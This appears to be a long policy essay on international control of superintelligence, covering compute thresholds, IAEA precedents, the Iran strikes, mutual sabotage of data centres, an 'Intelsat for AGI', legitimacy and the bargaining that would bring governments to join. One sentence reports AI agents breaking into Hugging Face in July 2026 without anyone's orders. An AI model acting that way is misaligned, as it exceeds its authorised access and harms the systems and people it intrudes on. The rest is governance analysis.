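A rival could also take a shortcut by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and paying only for improvements. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. With 10,000 H100s, a rival could add 10^23 FLOP of training in under three hours. The MIRI agreement bans further training beyond that amount, but Forethought's draft has no separate limit for it and doesn't specify whether the computation already spent on a downloaded model counts. A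 coalition that wanted a longer lead would have to stop companies from publishing new weights, in China as well as at home.

The coalition could keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel do so whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. But the coalition would then have to search for smaller sites, and the panel wouldn't know about methods a secret project kept to itself.

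Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of their jobs. In 2025 they also judged that it wasn't obvious existing models could do much to advance AI research. But AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a rival could use permitted models to find the forbidden methods.

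### How the IAEA works

Many proposals for AI inspections use the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign safeguards agreements with the agency. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The agency also uses about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals that reveal tampering. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places, but each country decides whether to accept it.

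If inspectors can't account for something, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 countries, none of which has a veto. The board can declare a country non-compliant and refer it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and any permanent member can veto either.

The inspectors did their job well in North Korea, but governments failed to stop the country from getting a bomb. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The United States also provided satellite images of two suspected waste sites. When the agency demanded access in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States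 froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had 14 years' warning, but the coalition might have only months in a fast intelligence explosion.

### Iran and the wars of 2025 and 2026

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, publicly exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. The 2015 nuclear deal limited enrichment and gave inspectors much more access, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped observing its limits.

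On June 12, 2025, the board again found Iran non-compliant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12 and that inspectors were due to visit on June 13. The attack prevented the visit, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

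A second war began on February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and again hit nuclear sites. In June the UN nuclear watchdog's board demanded access and an account of Iran's uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Ynet, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). It did so in September, for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but none of the bombed sites, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

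On November 15, Iran's deputy foreign minister said the International Atomic Energy Agency would have no access to the damaged nuclear sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions are met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he suspected the agency of wanting to find out how well American weapons had worked. Soviet officials had a similar fear about inspectors in 1946. Before the first war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran can now confirm where it is.

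The strikes may still have delayed an Iranian bomb. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that it had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged sites. But inspectors lost access because of the attacks, and missing uranium isn't proof that Iran is making a weapon. A coalition that bombed a data centre could face the same uncertainty with model weights, which are far easier to hide than uranium.

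### From rewards to force

Forethought's plan starts by rewarding countries for verifiable restraint. Countries in good standing can use the project's models, trade in AI products and share 10% of the equity, half of it split equally and half by population.

Suppose the project paid out $1 trillion in profit a year and all 184 UN members outside the nine founders were in good standing. A country of 50 million people would get about $600 million a year, and China would get almost $10 billion. These shares would give a small, poor country a good reason to cooperate. China's economy produces nearly $20 trillion a year, so the money alone would hardly persuade it to give up superintelligence. The promise not to use AI against China's sovereignty would matter more, if China could believe it. The draft gives the body no clear right to inspect non-members, so it is unclear how they would prove they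 had kept their side of the bargain.

A country that loses its good standing also loses all AI-related trade. This would hurt most countries badly but China much less, since it has its own chip industry and makes the best open-weight models. If AI becomes part of most products, the ban could cover nearly all trade. That would make it more powerful but also more expensive for the members, who would be tempted to make exceptions. The United States could also protect a friendly government from losing its good standing, because a ruling on good standing is a major decision.

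Denying chips is more targeted. Under Forethought's draft, only members have the right to buy chips as powerful as the H100, so even non-members in good standing would have to rely on the project's models. The MIRI agreement generally forbids chip sales to outsiders and is stricter about the machines that make chips. A new factory can supply a country for many years, while chips are usually replaced after a few. Because chips last a few years, a ban on selling them takes years to weaken a rival that already has a large stock.

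Sabotage is faster. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, a computer worm, to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. A similar attack on a data centre could corrupt a training run or damage the cooling system, but the rival could resume training from a saved copy of the model.

As a last resort, Article XII of the MIRI agreement allows "Protective Actions" against both members and non-members. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. They require credible evidence of a violation and must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker has to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues want the threat to be explicit so that nobody underestimates it.

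Any member can decide for itself that the evidence is good enough to act on, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Countries outside the agreement also haven't promised not to retaliate. The agreement bases pre-emptive strikes on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack.

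### A defensive coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance against a common enemy. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that deterrence would not be enough, because some governments and companies would believe they could win the race to superintelligence and would accept any risk. The coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build a superintelligence. That would be expensive, but at the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war.

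These examples show that bitter rivals can cooperate when they are frightened enough. In most of them, however, the enemy was already attacking. Stalin joined Britain's side only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. The allies were also fighting other countries, whereas an AI coalition would include the countries most able to build what its members feared. MIRI accepts that the threat is not external in the usual way. The comparison therefore explains why the United States and China might form a coalition better than it explains how they would trust each other inside one.

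### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states could restrain one another without a joint owner. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name modelled on the mutual assured destruction of nuclear powers. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb the site. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the escalation steps clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

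MAIM has the advantage of needing no treaty and little trust. It also relies on the fact that large data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend. But a government would have to act on a forecast that a rival's next model will be decisive, whereas under nuclear deterrence it would usually be responding to an attack it can see. If it waits too long, the rival may already have a system that can defend itself, but if it acts early, it may attack a country that was months or years from superintelligence or was never trying to build one.

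False accusations would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large data centres are secretly working on a forbidden system, and an intelligence agency flags 90% of them but also 5% of the innocent ones. It would accuse 18 guilty sites and 49 innocent ones, so almost three quarters of its accusations would be wrong. Inspections could correct many of these errors, but only if the suspect lets inspectors in and the accuser is willing to wait. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, before UN inspectors had finished looking for them.

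A government might also misjudge who had sabotaged it, or whether anyone had. Training runs crash for ordinary reasons, and a terrorist group could try to make its attack look Chinese. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without orders from anyone. If similar agents damaged a data centre in another country, that country's government might reasonably blame another state and strike back. Escalation would be especially dangerous between nuclear powers, since a cyberattack on a power grid could look like the start of a war.

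A state that expected sabotage would have strong reason to harden and hide its data centres, which would weaken MAIM further. A coalition would face the same threat of sabotage. To China, a superintelligence project run by the United States and eight allies would look much like a bid for dominance. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war among the threats that other countries might make against a purely American project. Including China, or at least letting its inspectors confirm that the project obeys agreed limits, would do more to prevent an attack than stronger defences would.

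### Enforcing the rules against the strongest member

The IAEA offers little guidance on restraining a superpower. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they accept the agency's inspections only voluntarily. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are better precedents. Under START I, signed in 1991, each side inspected the other's missile sites many times and could rebuild its own forces if it caught the other cheating. That remedy worked tolerably for missiles because neither side could win a decisive advantage in a few months. The United States accused Russia of breaking their treaty on intermediate-range missiles and withdrew in 2019, which ended the treaty.

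The MIRI agreement comes closest to this arrangement because China would watch the United States with its own intelligence services and inspectors. Either country could block a formal penalty, but neither could hide a large violation from the other for long. No country would be in a similar position in an Intelsat for AGI that excluded China. The United States' eight partners together have less compute than it does and depend on it for intelligence and, in most cases, military protection, so they wouldn't bomb an American data centre.

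The founders could best put pressure on the United States by restricting its supply of chips. The Netherlands could stop exporting ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder, but it would have to cooperate for the ban to work well. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, and Washington could retaliate, partly because ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in California. A ban could therefore punish the United States for a slow violation but would probably come too late to stop a sudden one.

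The partners could make their threat more believable by agreeing on it beforehand. For example, chip deliveries could stop automatically if two separate inspection teams reported a violation, unless the members other than the accused voted to continue them. No government would then have to decide when to confront Washington. Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to prevent a country from leaving the agreement they propose, including data centres in third countries and chips that need several governments' approval to keep working. The United States would have to accept such measures while it still needed its partners.

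Americans may be better placed than foreign governments to stop an American violation. Engineers could report it or refuse to take part, Congress could withhold money, and courts could order the government to obey a treaty that Congress had written into law. These protections are weakest against a president who can replace the engineers with AI and classify the project. Foreign inspectors should therefore have permanent access to the largest American sites from the start, and the right to report directly to Congress as well as to their own governments.

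## Representation and the claims of countries left out

The nine founding countries of an Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's population. The other 7.5 billion people would live with a monopoly that their governments had no part in designing. They might benefit from it, but they could still ask what entitles nine governments to make such decisions for them.

### What could give the body a right to rule

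Political theorists treat this as a question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. A superintelligence that is better than any politician at changing minds could persuade most of the world to accept its owners' authority, whether or not they had the right to rule. Widespread acceptance would then be much weaker evidence of that right than it is today.

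That right could come from consent. A government that signs a treaty agrees to follow it, but a dictator's signature shows little about what the population wants. Consent also means less when refusing does a country serious harm, and a country that rejected the founders' terms would lose all its AI-related trade. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of Buchanan and Keohane's theory, describes a common view that international institutions have become too powerful for the consent of states alone to justify them.

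Fair representation would give the people affected by decisions a voice in them, usually through someone they chose. People also have a reason to accept a body that gets good results, such as curing diseases and preventing wars, if no available alternative would do as well. An accountable body has to explain its decisions, and somebody can remove its leaders when they do badly.

An Intelsat for AGI would depend mostly on its results for its legitimacy. The founders would have consented to it, but outsiders would have no representatives on its board and no way to remove its director. The power to remove the director matters most when results are good at first, because people who come to depend on the body need a way to act if it gets worse. Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy includes the continuing consent of democratic governments. Nine signatures would be a small part of that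 consent, since Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a count of 88 democracies by V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems.

### The case for a small group of democracies

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies over one that includes every country. Their least controversial reason is feasibility. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and if supporters pushed hard for it, Washington might build AGI alone. In Forethought's plan, MacAskill calls the smaller group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only achievable way to give other countries any control. That gives an excluded country a good reason to prefer nine founders to one, but no reason to think the nine have a right to rule it.

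Another reason to prefer a coalition of democracies is protection against autocracy. V-Dem counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, so autocracies would start with a majority in a body with one vote per country. Almost 40% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, and only about 5% in countries that are becoming more democratic. MacAskill also argues that members of a democratic coalition would insist on checks and balances because each would fear domination by the others, and that the median democratic leader is much less likely to want autocracy than a leader picked at random. If each of the nine founders' leaders had an independent 20% chance of holding authoritarian aims, the chance that at least five of them did would be about 2%.

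That calculation assumes that the nine have equal power, but they wouldn't on ordinary decisions in an Intelsat for AGI. The argument therefore supports a coalition of democracies in which several members have to agree, but it doesn't support MacAskill's voting rule.

### Where the 64% comes from

In Forethought's note, MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They conclude that a global democracy might carry a higher risk of authoritarianism.

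The survey is real, but its publisher's headline figure is very different. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports median support for authoritarianism of 31% across all 24 countries, the figure MacAskill and Hadshar give for the likely members alone. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Balachandran's *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism* lists 77% for Indonesia, 71% for Mexico and 32% for the United States.

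MacAskill and Hadshar don't explain how they reached 64%, but they seem to have weighted each country by its population. India has about 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.4 billion people in the surveyed countries, so it would contribute 35 of the 64 points. The other 23 countries would average about 49%. Weighting by population makes sense if the coalition gives every person one vote, while Pew's median fits better if it gives every country one vote. MacAskill and Hadshar reject both rules, so neither figure describes the body they want.

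The list of likely members also affects the comparison. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a copy of the note that includes its footnotes, names eight: the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Americans make up nearly half of their combined population. If MacAskill and Hadshar weighted the 31% by population, it largely reflects the United States.

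The larger problem is that Pew asked respondents to judge each system as a way of governing their own country. An Indian who would welcome a powerful Indian prime minister may still be horrified by the idea of a foreign one who controls a superintelligence. Respondents could also approve of several systems. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* found majorities for representative democracy in every country surveyed, with a median of 77%, compared with 26% for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and the courts and 15% for military rule. Many people evidently like both elections and strong leaders. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone suggested abolishing it.

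Pew's results aren't very reassuring about the founders either. At least a quarter of people in the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea approved of rule by a strong leader, and The Independent reports that support for autocracy had risen significantly in Germany and South Korea. Among Americans under 30, 38% approved of at least one of the two authoritarian systems, as did 49% of South Koreans on the political right. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, about 18 months after the survey, and parliament voted it down within hours. That vote depended less on public opinion than on whether members of parliament could get into the building. So a coalition choosing its members should give more weight to courts, legislatures and past transfers of power than to a survey.

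### Does the first hundred million matter most?

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that most of the benefit of spreading power comes from avoiding a dictator. Going from one ruler to a system that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

A logarithmic measure counts every tenfold increase in the number of people represented as equally valuable. Representing the populations of the nine founding countries, about 770 million people, would then provide 90% of the gain from representing the whole world. But hardly anyone would accept that replacing one dictator with a junta of ten is worth almost as much as extending representation from those nine countries to all of humanity, which this measure also implies.

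MacAskill and Hadshar mainly want representation to provide a diversity of moral views, and the scale makes more sense for that purpose. A random sample of a few thousand people would include almost every common opinion, and millions more people would add few new ones. But the founding countries aren't a random sample. All nine are rich, five are mainly English-speaking, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. A view held by most Nigerians or Indonesians could be almost absent from the founders' populations, however large those populations are.

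Representation also protects people's interests, and a logarithmic scale is wrong for that purpose. If the coalition has to choose where to test a risky technology, a person in Bangladesh gains nothing from 770 million others having a say. On this view, every excluded person counts equally, and the founders are 9% of the way to full representation.

MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that most beings whose interests matter are future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, whom neither a small coalition nor a global democracy would represent. This counts against both arrangements, but it is a weak reason to leave out 7.5 billion people who could be consulted now.

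### The case for including everyone

Many theorists of democracy hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. This principle is hard to apply to most policies because their effects are scattered and small. But a superintelligence could transform every economy and disarm every army, so the principle clearly covers the whole world in this case.

All 193 members of the United Nations have accepted its Charter, which gives it an advantage over any smaller club of countries. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*. The panel writes assessments and controls nothing, but its appointment shows that almost every country can take part in choosing who advises them.

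In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) describes poorer countries' economic complaint that they supply data, energy, minerals and customers while the profits go to a handful of companies in two countries. AI agents are also learning to do the kinds of service work that some of these countries export. He argues that new institutions created only in Washington and allied forums will manage the transition for their members and leave everyone else with the consequences. China and 28 other countries set up their own AI organisation in July 2026, so excluded governments already have an alternative.

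Excluding countries could also make the project more dangerous for its members. MacAskill and Hadshar worry about theft and attacks, and also that outsiders who expect a world government may take shortcuts on safety.

Frequent deadlock would be a serious problem with universal membership. If each of V-Dem's 179 countries had one vote and decisions required a two-thirds majority, a proposal would need 120 votes to pass. The autocracies would need support from at least 29 democracies, and the democracies would need support from at least 32 autocracies. The same rule would protect each group from capture by the other. Universal membership would also give the government of a small autocracy a vote on behalf of people it doesn't allow to vote at home.

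But the coalition doesn't have to give everyone the same powers. A small group could run the system while a much wider group held a veto over a few decisions, such as whether to use it against a non-member. MacAskill and Hadshar would be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, but giving them the power to block an attack is far less dangerous than giving them the power to order one.

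### A tyranny with nowhere to flee

Some philosophers would object to the project even if every country belonged to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* sets out the argument that a global authority would become an inescapable global tyranny. Immanuel Kant feared that laws would lose their force as the territory they governed grew, so that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

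Kant expected a despotic world government to collapse because its laws would weaken as its territory grew. Dictatorships have usually ended because soldiers refused orders, allies deserted, the ruler died or a foreign army arrived. People could also sometimes leave, as more than two million East Germans had done for the West by the time the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. A world government with a loyal superintelligence might need no human soldiers and would face no foreign army. It might also enforce its laws as thoroughly in the most distant province as in the capital, so Kant's reason for expecting a collapse would no longer hold.

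The risk of tyranny is much more serious if tyranny can be permanent. If a free country has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 3% chance each year of ending, the country will be under tyranny about 14% of the time in the long run. If a tyranny can never end, the chance that one has begun reaches 39% after a century and keeps rising towards certainty. A risk that would be tolerable in one country among many is very hard to accept in a world government.

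Koenig-Archibugi's *The controversial case for a world government* disputes the assumption that world government would bring tyranny, and argues that it may be more plausible and more desirable than people think. The present system has also produced many tyrannies and wars. A world federation could divide power among courts, an elected assembly and national governments, as existing federations do. These divisions work because no branch can overpower the others, but in a coalition with one superintelligence, whoever controlled it might be able to ignore the courts.

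Keeping most countries out of the coalition would not give people a refuge from it, because a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could force outside countries to hand over people who fled there. The remedy has to limit what the coalition can do to anyone, whether it has nine members or 193.

### What the reserved shares are worth

The 10% of equity that Forethought's plan reserves for countries in good standing would be worth far more per person in a small country than in a large one. If all 184 UN members that aren't founders qualified and the project made $1 trillion a year, the half split equally would give each country 0.027% of the project, or about $272 million a year. The half split by population would add $6.70 per person.

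| Country | Population | Share of equity | Payment a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.027% | $272 million | about $27,000 |
| Kenya | 57 million | 0.065% | $650 million | about $11 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 1.0% | $10 billion | about $7 |

The half divided equally among countries would make a few tiny countries rich and do almost nothing for large ones. The American share would be about $1,500 per American, although the United States, unlike outsiders, would have paid for its equity. If fairness means treating people equally, the founders should distribute nearly all of the reserved equity by population. They might still divide a small part equally among countries to cover the fixed costs that even a tiny state faces, such as paying experts to follow the project.

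The small size of the dividend is a bigger problem than how it is divided. Seven dollars a year would hardly compensate an Indian programmer who had lost a job to the project's models. Cheap access to those models could be worth far more than the dividend, but the founders would decide which models to offer. The draft treaty also promises outsiders a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which might one day include minerals in space, but it doesn't define "fair".

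A promised share of a resource is worth little if the country best able to take the resource hasn't accepted the promise. Governments made a similar promise in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an authority to share the proceeds. The United States never joined, partly because it disliked those rules, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law.

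Most outside countries also couldn't gain a voice by investing. The board consists of countries that have provided more than 1% of the investment. If the project spent $1 trillion, a seat would cost over $10 billion, roughly 8% of Kenya's annual output. Only 23% of the project is on sale, so at most 22 countries could each buy more than 1%. Even if 22 did, and every founder had a seat, 162 UN members would have none.

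### Promises about sovereignty

Countries outside the coalition have reason to doubt the draft treaty's promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The other signatories helped Ukraine but didn't restore its borders.

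Russia has at least suffered consequences for breaking its word. There might be nobody able to punish a coalition with a superintelligence, so its promise would rest on goodwill alone. Outsiders could trust it more if the founders gave up some control before they became so powerful. For example, the founders could give groups of non-members shutdown switches, perhaps usable only if two world regions agreed. Outsiders could then stop the system without being able to run it. The founders would dislike this because it would expose them to blackmail, and the safeguard would be weak because a host government could still disable the switches. But if the founders refused even this kind of safeguard, outsiders would have only the coalition's promise to rely on.

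A guarantee of sovereignty also protects governments better than it protects people. In a dictatorship, it means the most powerful institution in the world has promised not to interfere with the dictator's rule.

### Who would attend the renegotiation

Temporary terms are meant to make the founders' privileges easier to accept. But non-members have no role in setting the permanent terms that are supposed to follow, so the same nine governments could renew their own privileges.

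The founders could fix this now by requiring outsiders to approve the permanent terms. The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote, is a useful model. Most of its decisions need 55% of the member states, and these must contain 65% of the EU's people, so neither the small countries nor the large ones can decide alone. If the coalition used the same thresholds for non-members, China and India could block new terms together, because they have about 38% of the people outside the founding countries. Lowering the population threshold to 50% would prevent this. The coalition should use population figures from the day the founders sign, so that nobody gains votes by creating digital citizens.

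Outsiders would still need a way to hold the founders to this, because a date in a treaty puts little pressure on a coalition that already controls everything under negotiation.

### A global citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, gives them time and expert evidence, and asks for their judgement. Because governments don't choose the members, an assembly could in principle represent people whose own governments don't represent them. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed using such assemblies for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*.

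In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that an assembly could help to slow the AI race. They compare AI development to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone. All the hunters prefer the stag, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the others. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. To trust one another, competitors in AI need verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators working for the companies can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both companies and states.

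The argument depends on the payoffs. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two governments, slowing down alone is worth nothing, and racing is worth 4 whatever the other does. A government should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will, and a trusted witness could give it that confidence. But if winning the race brings a decisive strategic advantage worth 12, each government does better by racing even if it is certain the other will stop, so a witness can't help. Landemore and Tang answer that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, so their plan works only on governments that believe this.

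Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) gives a more detailed plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft constitution within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify or replace the text. The UN would be the natural convener. The result would be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to chips and joint research.

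AI companies have taken early steps towards consulting people across many countries. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. Landemore accepts that such users don't represent humanity, and cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and covered a narrower range. A model that summarises a billion answers could therefore skew them towards its own values, and its maker would have an interest in the result.

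A lottery avoids much of this bias, though a small assembly could leave some groups out. An assembly of 100 people would contain about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and nine people from the founding countries. A group that makes up 1% of humanity would have a 37% chance of having no members. With 1,000 people, that chance would be less than one in 20,000. In an assembly of any size, members from China or Iran could fear reprisals when they went home, so they might need secret ballots and perhaps anonymity.

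An assembly that meets for a few weeks can't supervise a superintelligence day by day. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests more suitable work, such as setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and judging afterwards whether they acted legitimately. A coalition could give these judgements some force by requiring the board to vote again on its director whenever the assembly found a serious abuse. Without a consequence like this, the assembly would do little to hold officials accountable, though it would still add representation.

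Organisers have started smaller efforts to give citizens a say in global decisions. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly that was being set up and would discuss climate first. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation to become part of the UN's talks on AI, and sent recommendations for the next round in July 2026.

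### What the public wants

Opinion polls offer only indirect evidence about international control. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for their government to regulate AI, but they disagree about whom to trust with the job. In one survey, they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry. In Pew's polling, a median of 58% said that rule by experts instead of elected officials would be a good way to govern their country.

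These answers suggest that the public might prefer a technical body to a board of politicians, but they don't show that people would accept a foreign majority on the technical body. In 1945, far more Americans wanted an agreement against using the atomic bomb than wanted the UN Security Council to control it. A useful poll on superintelligence would name the body, its members and their votes, and would ask the same questions in Lagos and Jakarta as in Ohio.

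## Whether governments would join

Most countries would give up little by joining an international coalition to control a superintelligence, because they could never build one themselves. The United States and China might be able to, so their leaders would have to weigh a promised share of a joint system against a chance at sole ownership of one.

### What share a government would accept

Suppose a government thinks it might win a race to superintelligence, but that any race risks a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A coalition would be safer but would give the government only a share of the result. If losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth nothing, joining is the better choice when the offered share times the coalition's chance of avoiding catastrophe is greater than the government's chance of winning the race times the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race.

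If, for illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 20% in a race and 5% in a coalition, a government with a 60% chance of winning the race would need a share of 0.6 × 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 51%, to join the coalition. With a 70% chance, it would need about 59%. Because the coalition is safer, the share a government needs is about a sixth smaller than its chance of winning.

If the United States and China agreed that their chances were 70% and 30%, they would need shares of 59% and 25%, which would leave 16% for everyone else. But rivals tend to be optimistic. If China put its chance at 50% while the United States still put its own at 70%, they would need 101% in total, so no division could satisfy both.

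With these numbers, the 52% share that the Intelsat for AGI plan offers the United States would be enough if the US government put its chance of winning at 62% or less. China would not be a founder, and even if it bought the whole 23% on sale, that would be enough only if it put its own chance at 27% or less. The smaller founders would be much easier to satisfy, since a country with a 1% chance needs a 0.8% share and each of them would get nearly 1.9%.

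The result depends heavily on how dangerous each side thinks the race is, and on how much safer the coalition would be.

| Chance of winning alone | Share needed if the coalition cuts the risk from 20% to 5% | If it cuts the risk from 20% to 15% | If the risk is 5% either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| 60% | 51% | 56% | 60% |
| 70% | 59% | 66% | 70% |
| 90% | 76% | 85% | 90% |

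The third column may be more accurate for a coalition without China, because the race would continue. Such a coalition could also lose the race, which would make its shares worth even less.

President Trump's public position resembles the bottom right corner. In a speech to the UN on September 22, 2026, he said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A president who believed that the country was far ahead and that the warnings were wrong would see no reason to accept half of something it was about to win outright.

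### What the calculation leaves out

Half of an enormous gain may be almost as good as all of it. If the value of a share rises with its square root, so that a quarter of the system is worth half as much as the whole, the government with a 60% chance of winning would accept a share of about 26%. This assumption makes a deal look much easier to reach, but it fits wealth better than power, because in an Intelsat for AGI whoever held 52% of the votes could decide every ordinary question without the other 48%.

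A government might also place some value on losing the race. If it expected the winner to treat it fairly well, and valued that outcome at a fifth of winning, it would ask the coalition for a 57% share instead of 51%. A government that fears its rival therefore has more reason to join, although it would also find it harder to trust that rival inside the coalition. If the government thought there was only an 80% chance of ever receiving its promised share, it would need 63%.

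The odds that governments would join also change over time. While nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, each government should accept a moderate share, but a country that pulls ahead will demand more. Terms are therefore easiest to agree on early, when leaders have seen the least evidence that they need a deal.

Finally, leaders decide whether to join, and their interests differ from their countries'. In a Forethought note on governing an intelligence explosion, William MacAskill points out that leaders are already at the top of their societies and might lose that position in the upheaval. He also expects ideology to influence them, not just national advantage. Ideology and the risk of losing their position could both make leaders more willing to join, but a leader who wanted to keep power permanently would have a reason not to.

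### What might bring in the United States

MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI, which Forethought published, lists both inducements and threats. Allies would share the cost and promise the project first access to advanced chips, and guaranteed orders could let chipmakers expand production. A joint project might attract foreign experts who would hesitate to help the United States dominate their own countries, as well as American researchers who distrust their government, particularly under a president they dislike. It would also have more checks against any one person taking control.

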